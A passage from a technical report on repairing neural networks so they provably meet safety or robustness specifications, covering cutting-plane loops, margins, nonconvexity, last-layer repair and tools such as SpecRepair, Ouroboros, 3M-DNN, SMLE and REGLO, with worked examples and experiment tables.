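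In a robustness property, the size of a margin depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the last layer by 100 turns a lead of 10⁻⁶ into one of 10⁻⁴ without changing any classification. It also multiplies S by 100, so the step bound for a margin of 10⁻⁴ gets worse.

Some requirements leave little or no room for a margin. If an output must lie between 3 and 3.01, the safety score can't exceed 0.005, so a margin of 0.01 rules out every network. If the input boxes of two robustness properties touch and their classes differ, the two classes must tie where the boxes meet, so no positive margin is possible. By contrast, the linear regression models predict positions in a sorted list and may be off by 100 or 150 places, so a margin of 0.01 only reduces an error limit of 100 to 99.99.

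Even a tiny safety margin can more than double the distance to the nearest repair. Suppose that a network has one weight θ, originally −1, and a safety score of max(θ − 1, −|θ|) at every input. The network is safe when the score is at least 0, which holds at θ = 0 and for θ ≥ 1, so the nearest repair is θ = 0, at distance 1. The score there is exactly 0, so requiring a margin δ > 0 rules this repair out. The nearest repair is then θ = 1 + δ, at distance 2 + δ.

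## Computing new weights when the problem is not convex

With a margin, the loop stops after finitely many rounds as long as each master step returns weights that satisfy all the cuts. In a convex problem, a standard solver can find such weights, minimise J over them, or prove that none exist. The master problem of a neural network is not convex, even with a single cut. Take a network with two hidden neurons and the output

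$$\theta_2 \max(0,\, \theta_1 x) + \theta_4 \max(0,\, \theta_3 x) - 1 .$$

Suppose the output must be at least 0 at x = 1. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both satisfy this cut, and they describe the same network with its neurons swapped. Halfway between them, all four weights are 1/2 and the output is −1/2, which violates the cut. The constraint is therefore not convex, because a convex constraint would allow every point between two permitted ones.

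The examples below are worked out here unless they come with a source.

### Limits of local minimisers

If the master step returns local minimisers and the loop stops, the final weights are a local minimiser of the full repair problem (Proposition 4.1). If the loop runs forever, any limit of the weights is still safe, but it need not be a local minimiser, because each θₖ is optimal only within some neighbourhood, and these neighbourhoods may shrink to zero radius over the rounds.

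To see this, add a second weight w to the one-bias network. It lies between −1 and 1 and has no effect on the output. Let the objective be

$$J(b, w) = (|b| + |w|)(1 - |w|) .$$

After k cuts the bias must be at least bₖ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Moving w away from 0 at this bias changes J by |w|(2⁻ᵏ − |w|), which is positive when |w| < 2⁻ᵏ. So b = bₖ with w = 0 is a local minimiser of the master problem, but the bound on |w| within which it is best shrinks from 1/8 in round 3 to less than 0.001 in round 10. The weights converge to b = 1 and w = 0, which is safe but is not a local minimiser, because any change in w there lowers J.

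This objective is contrived. The problem does not arise if there is a single radius r such that every θₖ has the lowest objective value among the weights within r of it that satisfy its cuts. Any safe weights closer than r to the limit are then within r of θₖ once k is large enough. Since safe weights satisfy every cut, their objective value is at least J(θₖ), and therefore at least the value at the limit.

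When θₖ is only a local minimiser, J(θₖ) can also fall from one round to the next. Without a lower bound, the user cannot tell how much a better repair would reduce J.

### When the solver wrongly finds no repair

If a global solver finds no weights in Θ that satisfy the cuts, there is no repair in Θ, but a local solver may find none even when a repair exists.

Many repair tools change the weights by gradient descent. The derivative of max(0, a) is 0 for negative a and 1 for positive a. It does not exist at a = 0, where common software uses 0. In the one-bias network, the first worst input is x = 0, where the value entering the first neuron is b − x = 0. The software therefore computes a derivative of 0 for the score with respect to b. If only b may change, gradient descent leaves it at 0, however large the penalty for the violation. Yet b = 1/2 satisfies the cut, and gradient descent starting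 at b = 0.001 could have found it, because the derivative there is 2.

If all seven weights may change, gradient descent does repair this network, but the result is poor. Both hidden neurons have input 0 at x = 0, so only the output bias has a nonzero derivative. Raising it from −1 to 0 makes the network safe on the whole interval. Under the earlier objective |b| + 10d, where d is the total change in the other six weights, this repair has value 10, while the repair b = 1 has value 1. Gradient descent's repair is not a local minimiser, because raising b by a small amount t and lowering the output bias by t would keep the network safe and reduce the objective by 9t. Proposition 4.1 therefore does not apply to that repair, although the loop has stopped.

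Worst inputs often lie on such kinks. For fixed weights, the score is piecewise linear in x, so it takes its minimum at a corner of one of the pieces. In the five-dimensional box of φ2, at least five boundaries meet at each corner. These may be faces of the box or places where a hidden neuron switches on or off or two competing advisories tie.

A large network usually has many other neurons through which the derivative can pass, so a few zeros may do little harm. In support of this, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing SpecRepair's search to the lowest score led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first negative one.

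Flat regions are harder to escape than single kinks. Boetius and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods cannot remove the counterexamples in their Proposition 4.2, because the worst ones lie where the score is flat. They conclude that this example cannot be used to study whether a loop that uses such methods terminates.

Restarting from several sets of weights may help, but starting from weights known to be safe is more reliable. For φ2, the crude repair that gives "clear of conflict" the same score as "weak left" would provide such weights. A solver that starts there and accepts only steps that keep the cuts satisfied will always have weights that satisfy them, though the result may be close to the crude repair.

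### Linear cuts can remove safe weights

Cutting-plane methods from convex optimisation keep the master problem easy by making every cut linear. Kelley's method replaces the score at a counterexample with its tangent at the current weights:

$$g(\theta_k, x_k) + \nabla_\theta g(\theta_k, x_k) \cdot (\theta - \theta_k) \ge 0 .$$

If J is linear too, the master problem becomes a linear program. When the score is a concave function of the weights, its graph never rises above a tangent, so the tangent is at least 0 wherever the score is. The linear cut requires only that the tangent be at least 0, so it removes no safe weights.

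The score of a network is generally not concave in its weights. With a single hidden neuron, the output θ₂ max(0, θ₁x) − 1 at x = 1 gives the cut θ₁θ₂ ≥ 1 for positive weights. At θ = (0.5, 0.5) the score is −0.75 and both derivatives are 0.5, so the linear cut is

$$-0.75 + 0.5(\theta_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(\theta_2 - 0.5) \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_1 + \theta_2 \ge 2.5 .$$

The linear cut excludes (1, 1), the point nearest to (0.5, 0.5) that satisfies the true cut. The nearest point that the linear cut allows is (1.25, 1.25), which is 50% further away.

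Using √(θ₁θ₂) − 1 as the safety score would avoid the error here. For positive weights, it is concave and has the same sign as θ₁θ₂ − 1. Its tangent at (0.5, 0.5) gives the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 2, which keeps every permitted point.

No choice of score can do this for the network with two hidden neurons. Any linear cut that allows both working networks, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), also allows the point halfway between them, where the network fails.

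If a loop keeps such tangents permanently, it may report that no repair exists when one does, and J(θₖ) is no longer a lower bound even if the solver is exact. The final weights are still safe if a verifier approves them. Tangents are harmless when used only temporarily, inside the master step. The solver can take a short step using a tangent, compute the true score at the new weights and form a new tangent there, while only the true cuts stay on the list.

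### Dropping old cuts

The convergence proof requires all weights computed after round k to satisfy the cut from that round, so it fails if the oldest cuts are discarded. Keeping every cut slows down the master step as the list grows.

Keeping only the newest cut can make the loop cycle even in a convex problem. Suppose a linear model's output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ must be at least 1 for every x on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which requires θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≥ 1. The repair minimises the distance from the original weights (0, 0), and the first counterexample is (1, 0). Its cut gives the weights (1, 0), whose worst input is (0, 1). If the master problem keeps only the cut from this new input, it then returns the weights (0, 1), whose worst input is (1, 0). The weights alternate forever, and adding a margin does not prevent this. If the master problem keeps both cuts, it returns (1, 1) and the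 loop stops.

Blankenship and Falk allow the loop to drop cuts only when the objective and the constraints are convex. Convexity makes it possible to tell which cuts the loop can spare. Suppose that J is the squared distance from the original weights θ° and that the loop drops only cuts with slack, meaning those whose score at θₖ is above 0. In a convex problem, removing slack cuts does not change the solution, so θₖ is still the point nearest to θ° that satisfies the remaining cuts. The next weights also satisfy those cuts, and a standard property of nearest points in convex sets gives

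$$J(\theta_{k+1}) \ge J(\theta_k) + \|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2 .$$

J therefore rises in every round, so the method cannot cycle. J never exceeds the cost J* of the best safe repair, so the squared step lengths add up to at most J* and the steps shrink to 0. The weights θₖ₊₁ satisfy the newest cut, which θₖ violates, so by continuity the violation also shrinks to 0. In the linear model, the first cut has no slack at (1, 0), so this rule keeps it.

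In a nonconvex problem, a cut with slack may still be needed to block a distant solution with a lower objective value. Suppose a model with one weight computes θx, its output must stay out of the open interval from −1 to 2 for all x with 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 2, and we minimise |θ|. The cut at x = 1 requires θ ≤ −1 or θ ≥ 2, and the cut at x = −1 requires θ ≥ 1 or θ ≤ −2. With both cuts, θ = 2 is an optimal solution. The cut at x = −1 then has slack, because the output there is −2. But without that cut, the solution to the master problem would be θ = −1, which violates it. In a larger problem, if a third counterexample ruled out 2 but not −1, the loop could alternate between these two values forever.

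### Penalties and added training data

SpecRepair turns the cuts into penalties. For known counterexamples x₁, …, xᵥ, it minimises

$$J(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{v} \mu_i \max(0,\, -g(\theta, x_i)) ,$$

where J is the training loss and every μᵢ starts at 1. After each training run, the tool doubles the penalty weight of every counterexample that still fails and trains again. It leaves this inner loop only when none fails.

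This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the violation. Unlike a squared penalty, it can enforce a cut exactly at a finite weight μ. For J = |θ| and the cut θ ≥ 1, the solution is θ = 0 when μ is below 1 and θ = 1 when μ is above 1. A squared penalty μ(1 − θ)² would give θ = 1 − 1/(2μ) for μ above 1/2, which never reaches 1. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues started at μ = 1/16, and five doublings from that value are enough in this example.

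Because of the final check, SpecRepair enforces the counterexamples it is working on if training succeeds. However, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe a repair step that receives only the counterexamples from the latest search, whereas Boetius and colleagues analyse a loop that keeps them all. If SpecRepair discards earlier counterexamples, they may return, and neither the convergence proof nor the argument with a margin applies.

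In the 2021 tests, SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases within three hours. Six ran out of time, and the verifier gave no answer in the other two. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, SpecRepair made the classifier robust around a single image in all 100 cases. It also succeeded with all ten groups of ten images and with three of four groups of 25. It repaired 88 of 100 cases for a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

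Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tested DL2, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss but does not guarantee that the final network meets the property. DL2 repaired only three of the 36 ACAS Xu cases and ten of the 100 MNIST cases. On CIFAR10, though, it repaired all 100 cases, with a median accuracy of 61.8% compared with 69.6% for SpecRepair. A penalty can therefore work well, but confirming each repair requires separate verification.

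Part of the convergence proof still holds if training leaves each known counterexample with a violation of at most s. If the weights and inputs are bounded, the searches are exact and every counterexample is kept, any limit of the weights gives a network that violates the property by at most s. Tightening the constraints by a satisfaction constant of at least s offsets this violation.

Ouroboros influences the weights less directly. Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021) introduced it in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* for database indexes that predict where a key is stored. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop of training and verification. To repair a linear regression model, it adds the counterexamples to the training data and refits the model by least squares.

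Adding a counterexample to the training data moves the model toward meeting the requirement but does not guarantee that the model meets it. Suppose a model predicts a single constant, 100 training points have the value 0, and a counterexample requires the constant to be at least 1. Adding this point once with the value 1 raises the least-squares fit from 0 to 1/101. Adding it 100 times raises the fit to 1/2, and the fit stays below 1 however many copies are added.

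Boetius and colleagues reimplemented Ouroboros, because the original code was not public, and compared three methods on the 100 regression models that predict positions in a sorted list. These success rates include models that were already safe:

| Method | Error limit 100 | Error limit 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Exact quadratic program | 72% | 97% |

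The exact method finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small margin. So at the stricter limit, Ouroboros failed to repair 42 models that could have been made safe, and SpecRepair failed to repair 14. The regression problems are convex, so nonconvexity cannot explain these failures. Some may have occurred because Ouroboros was limited to five repair rounds and SpecRepair to two.

### Computing the weights with a verifier

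*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks Using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier for the master step. The resulting changes are provably minimal and require no retraining. The method changes one layer at a time, for a good mathematical reason.

If the input is fixed and only one layer's weights can change, the values entering that layer's neurons depend linearly on those weights. The layers after it form an ordinary ReLU network. The master step then has to find a change of at most a given size that makes all the known counterexamples pass. This problem has the same form as a verification problem, with the weights in place of the inputs, so mixed-integer linear programming can solve it too. If the solver completes the search, it either finds a change that satisfies every cut or proves that no change to that layer within that size does.

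The encoding needs separate yes-or-no variables for each counterexample, because different counterexamples activate different neurons. An ACAS Xu network needs up to 300 variables per counterexample if the first layer changes and up to 50 if the sixth does. With 100 counterexamples, changing the first layer can therefore require 30,000 variables. If two layers change together, the constraints contain products of their weights and are no longer linear.

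Every run of the method on the ACAS Xu cases of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues reached the three-hour limit. They left the method out of the MNIST comparison because the underlying verifier, Marabou, failed to generate counterexamples there.

*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to several layers. Its tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network into parts and chooses new values for the neurons at each split. The first part must then produce these values, and the next part must turn them into the right output. Only one layer changes in each part, so the single-layer method can handle it. In a toy network, the smallest single-layer repair changes the weights by a total of 2.21, while a two-layer repair changes them by 2.11.

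The result depends on the values chosen at the split. Refaeli and Katz plotted the size of the weight change against these values for a small network and found that the resulting function is not convex. A greedy search, which always moves to the neighbouring choice with the smallest weight change, may therefore get stuck in a local minimum. They compared it with Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores choices that look worse at first. Over 100 repairs of an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons, the largest change to any weight averaged 0.0133 with the greedy search and 0.0139 with the tree search. So local minima do not seem to have put the greedy search at a disadvantage here, although both methods could have missed a better repair.

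Changing a second layer also brought little benefit. Across 2,000 repairs of one misclassified image each, the largest change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. All these repairs correct one or two given images, so they test the master step but not the full repair loop.

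### A short list of hard constraints

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) makes the master step easier by changing the network's design. The hidden layers compute a vector z, the network clips each entry of z to a range, and a linear last layer computes the output from the clipped vector. Two much simpler models calculate the ends of these ranges from the input. The counterexample search can then leave out the hidden layers and consider every vector within the ranges. The search takes less computation this way, but it may return a vector that the hidden layers never produce. The resulting cut can exclude safe weights, just as an invalid linear cut can.

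The master step changes only the last layer. It finds the smallest change that satisfies every stored counterexample as a hard constraint. If the requirement is a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, this is a quadratic program. If certain classes must never appear together, the solver also needs binary variables for the predicted classes. One repair round runs after every gradient step, and a full repair runs at the end of training.

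The list holds a fixed number of counterexamples, and once it is full, each new one replaces the oldest. Francobaldi and Lombardi say that they have not yet analysed convergence in detail, so they limit the number of rounds. Even so, every model in their study achieved the guarantee. A list of one counterexample was enough for the linear requirements, and a list of ten for the exclusive classes. The tests covered nine synthetic regression tasks, 25 time series and five classification datasets, with several requirements for each.

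A list of one can work for linear requirements if each repair starts from the current weights instead of the original ones. In the linear model above, the weights then go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the loop stops. In general, moving to the nearest point that satisfies a convex cut brings the weights closer to every safe choice, so later rounds do not undo earlier progress. Constraints on exclusive classes are not convex, so this argument does not apply to them.

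The success rates below come from different tasks and do not rank the methods.

| Method | Known counterexamples | Networks | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair (Bauer-Marquart and colleagues) | Penalised until the current ones pass | ACAS Xu, 6 × 50 neurons; MNIST, 5 × 100; convolutional CIFAR10 network | 28 of 36; 100 of 100; 88 of 100 |
| Ouroboros, as reimplemented by Boetius and colleagues | Discouraged through added data | Linear regression with one input | 30% or 77%, depending on the error limit |
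| Single-layer change (Goldberger and colleagues) | Enforced | ACAS Xu, 6 × 50 | None within three hours |
| 3M-DNN (Refaeli and Katz) | Enforced | MNIST, 6 × 20 | No failed single-layer step |
| SMLE (Francobaldi and Lombardi) | Enforced while on the list | Regression, forecasting and multi-label networks | All reported models |

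## Repair problems in which the classical guarantees hold

Some restricted repair problems keep the classical guarantees. If the worst inputs come from a finite list, the loop stops without a margin. If the master problem is convex, the solver can find an optimal repair or prove that none exists. These restrictions mean using a simpler model or allowing the repair to change only some of the weights. Small examples and arguments without a named source are again this report's own.

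### Models that are linear in the input

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops if X is a closed and bounded polytope, such as a box, and the safety score is a linear function of the input plus a constant (Theorem 4.3). The score may depend on the weights in any way, and J can be any function for which the master problems have solutions. The theorem covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no ReLU between them.

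With the weights fixed, the inner problem is a linear program over X, so its minimum occurs at a corner of X. Suppose the search in round l returns a corner xₖ already on the list. The weights θₗ satisfy the cut from that corner, so g(θₗ, xₖ) ≥ 0. Since xₖ is a worst input for θₗ, every other input also scores at least 0, and the loop stops. Each earlier round therefore used a new corner, so the number of cuts can't exceed the number of corners. By Proposition 4.1, the final weights are a minimiser of the full problem.

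The published proof assumes that the search returns corners, but when several corners tie, the search may return a point between them. The loop still stops, because each face of the polytope, such as an edge or a side, can produce at most one cut, and a polytope has finitely many faces. A linear function that takes its minimum inside a face is constant on that face. If a later worst input lies inside the same face as an earlier one, it therefore has the same score as the earlier input, which is at least 0 because of the earlier cut, and it needs no new cut.

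A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but one with 784 inputs has about 10^236. For a linear model on a box, it is easier to skip the loop and write down the worst corner directly. As Mutapcic and Boyd point out, each input takes its lowest value if the score rises with it and its highest value if the score falls. If the score is w·x + c and the box has centre m and half-widths rᵢ, the infinitely many constraints reduce to

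$$w \cdot m + c - \sum_i r_i |w_i| \ge 0 ,$$

which is a single convex constraint on w and c.

Requirements joined by "and" cause no difficulty, because the repair can treat them as separate properties. An "or" can make the loop run forever, even for a linear model. One example has outputs y₁ = c − x − 1 and y₂ = x − 1 for x between 0 and 2, and requires at least one of them to be non-negative. The repair may change only the bias c, which starts at 0, and minimises |c|. The score is the maximum of the two outputs. With c = 2b, this score equals the output of the one-bias network on which the loop never stops, so c takes the values 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, ..., approaching 2. The ACAS Xu property φ2 joins four alternatives by "or", so the theorem would not cover it even if the networks were linear.

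### Single neurons

Theorem 4.4 of Boetius and colleagues covers some nonlinear models. It requires X to be a box and the score to be continuous and monotone in each input with the others fixed. A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron with a linear requirement on its output meets this condition. So does a linear classifier, which is a single sigmoid neuron.

A worst input at a corner can be found by starting from any worst input and moving one coordinate at a time to a side of the box, each in a direction in which the score does not rise. Since the score never rises, the final corner is also a worst input. If the search always returns such a corner, the counting argument for linear models applies.

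Boetius and colleagues call the condition on the search weak, because moving to a corner takes little work. However, the theorem does need it. Consider the score

$$g(b, x) = 2\max(0,\, b - x) + b - 1$$

for x between 0 and 1, with |b| as the objective. It never rises with x, and the smallest safe value is b = 1. At any b between 0 and 1, all inputs from b upwards tie for the worst score. If the search returns x = b, the next value is (1 + 2b)/3, so b runs through 0, 1/3, 5/9, 19/27 and so on without reaching 1. If the search returns the corner x = 1, its cut requires b ≥ 1 and the loop stops.

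A network with only two ReLU neurons can fail to be monotonic. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|, which has its minimum at 0 rather than at an end of the interval. A deeper ReLU network is monotonic if its weights are all nonnegative, whatever its biases, because its output then never decreases as an input grows. The theorem applies to such a network as long as the repair keeps the weights nonnegative. But the network cannot represent a function that increases with an input in some places and decreases in others, as with the angle to an intruder.

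### A quadratic program for database indexes

The regression models that Boetius and colleagues repaired come from learned database indexes. Each index covers a sorted list of 190,000 random integers. A small neural network assigns a key to one of ten blocks, and a regression model for that block predicts the key's position in the list. The experiment used ten indexes and therefore 100 regression models.

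The specification has one property for each key assigned to a model. Each property requires the prediction to be within ε of the key's true position for all integers between the previous key and the next one. A linear prediction takes its extreme values at the two ends of this interval, so it is enough to enforce the upper and lower error limits there. This gives four linear inequalities per key, or nearly 78,000 for a typical model with about 19,400 keys.

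The model's training loss, the mean squared error, is a convex quadratic function of its two parameters, a slope and an intercept. The full repair problem is therefore a quadratic program, which the solver Gurobi can solve without searching for counterexamples. This method, which is exact, succeeded for 72% of the models at ε = 100 and for 97% at ε = 150, ahead of SpecRepair and Ouroboros.

The method failed on 28% of the models at ε = 100. No other repair method could have repaired these models, unless the failure was due only to the small margin this method requires. Repairing them requires a looser error limit, smaller blocks or a more flexible model, though the theorem may not cover a more flexible model. Boetius and colleagues found the method's running time competitive but say that their implementations do not allow a fair comparison.

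### Changing only the last layer

The master problem can be convex even if the network has nonlinear hidden layers, as long as the repair changes only the last layer. The hidden layers turn an input x into a vector h(x), and the last layer computes Wh(x) + v, which is linear in W and v for any fixed x. If the requirement is that a set of linear inequalities all hold, and J is the squared distance from the original weights, the master problem is therefore a convex quadratic program, as in SMLE. In an ACAS Xu network, such a repair changes at most 255 of the 13,305 weights.

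For example, let the output be

$$w_1 \max(0, x) + w_2 \max(0, x - 1)$$

and require it to be at most 1 for x between 0 and 2. The original weights are (4, 0).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Worst input | Output there | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 8 | 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 |
| (1.2, −1.4) | 1 | 1.2 | w₁ ≤ 1 |
| (1, −1) | all from 1 to 2 | 1 | none |

The point nearest to (4, 0) that satisfies the cut at x = 2 is (1.2, −1.4). This lowers the output at x = 2 to 1 but leaves a peak of 1.2 at x = 1. With a second cut at x = 1, the nearest point that satisfies both is (1, −1). The output then rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so the loop stops.

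In this example, the kinks stay at x = 0 and x = 1 in every round because they depend only on the hidden layer. The output is linear between them, so one of the inputs 0, 1 and 2 is always a worst input.

The same holds for hidden layers of any depth. They divide the polytope X into finitely many smaller polytopes on which h is linear, and a last-layer repair does not change this division, so the counting argument for faces applies to all the pieces together. With an exact search and linear requirements joined by "and", last-layer repair therefore stops after finitely many rounds, even without a margin. The argument does not cover the one-bias network, because its repair moves a hidden neuron's kink.

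This gives no practical limit on the number of rounds, since the number of pieces can be enormous. The inner problem also stays as hard as before, because the verifier still has to search X through all the hidden layers, for instance with mixed-integer programming.

For φ2 the master problem is not convex even with the hidden layers fixed, because each cut requires only one of four inequalities to hold. The boundaries where two advisories tie also move with the last-layer weights. One remedy is to require the same inequality everywhere, such as y₂ ≥ y₁. The crude repair that copies the weights of "weak left" satisfies this requirement, so a repair always exists. However, a repair restricted in this way may be further from the original network than one that uses different inequalities in different parts of X.

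### Safe weights before the loop stops

The plain loop produces only unsafe weights until it stops. In a convex problem, Mutapcic and Boyd can make them safe at any step by mixing them with a Slater point, which is a set of weights whose worst score s is above 0. For linear requirements on the last layer, the worst score is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave in the weights. If the current weights have a worst score of −v, a mixture that gives the Slater point a share of v/(v + s) therefore has a worst score of at least 0.

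In the example with two weights, (0, 0) is a Slater point with s = 1. After one cut, the weights (1.2, −1.4) have v = 0.2, so the Slater point gets a share of 1/6 and the mixture is about (1, −1.17). These weights are safe and lie 3.22 from the original ones. Solving the master problem showed that no safe weights are closer than 3.13, and the best repair is at 3.16. A user could stop here with a safe network, knowing a limit on how much better another repair could be.

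A different approach is to aim for the interior of the safe set from the start, as Mehrotra and Papp (2013), in *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming*, do. In the notation used here, their master problem maximises a number σ subject to

$$J(\theta) + \sigma \le J_{\text{best}} \quad \text{and} \quad g(\theta, x_j) \ge s_j \sigma \ \text{ for every cut } j .$$

J_best is the lowest cost of any safe weights found so far, or an initial upper bound. The positive numbers sⱼ control how far the solution stays from each cut. The solver makes the margin σ as large as it can while still requiring a cost below J_best. The method then adds a cut if the new weights are unsafe, or lowers J_best if they are safe. In both cases it may drop some cuts that have slack.

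In the example, let J be the distance from (4, 0), set sⱼ = 1 and start with J_best = 4, the value of J at the zero weights. After the cut at x = 2, the method returns weights of about (0.96, −1.52), which are already safe and give J = 3.40. The plain loop's weights are still unsafe at that point.

Mehrotra and Papp assume that Θ is convex, closed and bounded, that a Slater point exists, and that each constraint is convex with bounded slopes. Whenever the worst violation exceeds a tolerance, which may be 0, the search must find a counterexample, but not necessarily the worst one. An early-exit verifier meets this requirement. Under these conditions, the method either stops at weights that are optimal within the tolerance or approaches such weights in the limit.

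They also prove a rate of convergence. Let η be the worst score at the Slater point θˢ, let B bound both the slopes and the numbers sⱼ, and let J* be the optimal cost. Once σ is below η/B, every round that finds safe weights reduces the gap between J_best and J* by at least the fraction

$$\frac{\eta - B\sigma}{\eta + B\,(J(\theta^s) - J^*)} .$$

With η = 1, B = 2 and a Slater point whose objective value is 2 above the optimum, this fraction approaches 1/5 as σ shrinks. Convergence is therefore linear between the rounds that add cuts. This rate does not bound the number of cuts the method adds, so it does not give a total running time.

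Kortanek and No proposed a similar method in 1993 that replaces each curved constraint with tangents. On a standard test problem with two variables, Mehrotra and Papp's method needed one cut and 39 improvements of the best solution to bring σ below 10⁻⁷, while the tangent method needed eight cuts and 43 improvements. The problem is unusually easy because the same constraint is the most violated one everywhere. With an exact search, the plain loop would solve it after one cut. On another example, with 20 and 40 variables, the tangent method took considerably longer than Mehrotra and Papp's.

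If the requirements on the last layer are linear, the two methods use the same cuts, so curved cuts have no advantage. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (2023) also analyses the convergence rate of a cutting-plane method with an inexact search.

### REGLO and global robustness

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies convex last-layer repair to global robustness. This property requires the outputs at each pair of inputs x and x + Δx to differ by at most ε, for every x in X and every permitted change Δx. It includes a form of fairness, for example that changing only a person's age must hardly affect a credit score.

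If two inputs violate the property, the network's slope somewhere between them must exceed ε divided by the diameter of the set of permitted changes. A ReLU network has a constant slope on each linear piece, so a mixed-integer program can search for pieces whose slope exceeds this threshold, one at a time.

For each steep piece, a verifier bounds the possible change Δz in the last hidden layer. REGLO then finds the smallest change Δθ to the last-layer weights θ that satisfies

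$$\|(\theta + \Delta\theta)\,\Delta z\| \le \epsilon$$

for every Δz within the bounds. Each such constraint covers a whole piece instead of a single counterexample, and it is convex in Δθ. Setting Δθ = −θ makes the output constant, so a solution always exists. The bounds may include values of Δz that no input produces, in which case the change is larger than necessary. Fu and colleagues leave the earlier layers alone because changing them would make the problem nonconvex.

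A repair can make other pieces too steep, so REGLO searches again after each repair and keeps the old constraints. Repairs don't change which inputs belong to each piece, so the process ends after finitely many rounds.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the final network satisfies the property, but the proof seems to have a gap. The constraint for a steep piece covers pairs whose first input lies in that piece, but the two inputs of a violating pair may lie on opposite sides of it. Suppose inputs may change by up to 1 and ε is also 1, so a piece counts as steep if its slope exceeds 1/2. Let the output rise by 0.25 from x = −0.5 to 0, by 0.75 from 0 to 0.1 and by 0.25 from 0.1 to 0.6, and let it be constant elsewhere. Only the middle piece is steep. No input in it has a partner within distance 1 whose output differs by more than 1, so REGLO with exact bounds would leave the network unchanged.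 But the output rises by 1.2 between x = −0.45 and x = 0.55, which violates the property. Extending each constraint to all inputs within the permitted distance of the steep piece would close the gap.

The experiments on credit risk and traffic signs used a weaker version, which repaired 30 regions found by random sampling. An attack gave a lower bound on the largest change in output, and a verifier gave an upper bound.

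| Test (permitted change ε) | Largest change found | Verified upper limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, all ages (0.01) | 1.31 → 0.028 | 12.5 → 0.29 | 76.6% → 75.6% |
| Credit risk, ages 25–54 (0.01) | 0.68 → 0.0053 | 6.46 → 0.039 | 76.6% → 69.3% |
| Traffic signs, class 0 (0.5) | 5.6 → 0.2 | 232.3 → 7.6 | 98.1% → 97.4% |
| Traffic signs, class 20 (0.5) | 8.3 → 0.08 | 240.2 → 2.3 | 98.1% → 90.9% |

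The networks became far more robust, but none of these verified limits is below ε, so the results do not prove the property. In the test with all ages, the attack found a change of 0.028, which exceeds the permitted 0.01. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 0.9% in the credit tests, but the network for ages 25 to 54 lost 7.3 percentage points.

In reported experiments on three smaller security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, REGLO satisfied the property each time, taking between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. VGRP, a method that trains a classifier to be globally robust, took more than two hours on two of the datasets and did not finish the third within 24 hours.

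### Convex training of two-layer networks

Training can sometimes be convex even when the hidden layer changes. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, 2020) shows this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a convex loss and weight decay. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive at each training input. Once this pattern is fixed, the neuron's output at those inputs is linear in its incoming weights. The convex problem has variables for every possible pattern and linear constraints that enforce each pattern.

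The approach can include safety cuts if the counterexamples are added to the inputs that define the patterns. Two neurons with the same pattern and output weights of the same sign can then be merged into one without changing the output at any of these inputs or increasing the weight decay. Each cut depends only on the output at one of these inputs, so merging does not affect it. If the requirement is linear, the cut is a linear constraint in the convex problem.

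This would give a global solution to the master problem only if the hidden layer is wide enough to hold the solution and J is a loss with weight decay instead of the distance from the original weights. Each new counterexample can split existing patterns in two, according to whether the neuron is active there. For 1,000 listed inputs with five coordinates and a bias, there can be about 1.65 × 10¹³ patterns. Using only a sample of them keeps the problem small, but the solver may then miss the best repair or wrongly report that none exists. The kinks still move between rounds, so convexity does not guarantee that the loop stops. The verifier also still has to check all of X.

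### What the last layer cannot repair

A last-layer repair cannot separate inputs that the hidden layers map to the same vector. More generally, it can place one region of inputs in class A and another in class B, each with a strict lead, exactly when a hyperplane separates the two sets of hidden vectors with a gap between them. If the vectors for class A include (0, 0) and (1, 1) and those for class B include (1, 0) and (0, 1), no such hyperplane exists, because both pairs have the midpoint (1/2, 1/2). The convex master problem is then infeasible, which proves that no last-layer repair exists, but changing an earlier layer may still help.

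Even when a last-layer repair exists, it may change the network's output at many inputs that were already safe. In the one-bias network, a last-layer repair has to raise the output bias by 1, which changes the output by at least 1 at some already safe inputs. Raising the hidden bias from 0 to 1 is an equally large change, but it leaves the output unchanged for all x ≥ 1.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Refaeli and Katz gained almost nothing from changing a second layer, but they tested this only on single images. Francobaldi and Lombardi always succeeded by repairing only the last layer, but they did so during training, so the hidden layers could adapt. As of autumn 2026, no study seems to have compared repairing the last layer with repairing all layers on already trained networks and whole regions of inputs.

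## Local reduction: following the worst inputs as the weights change

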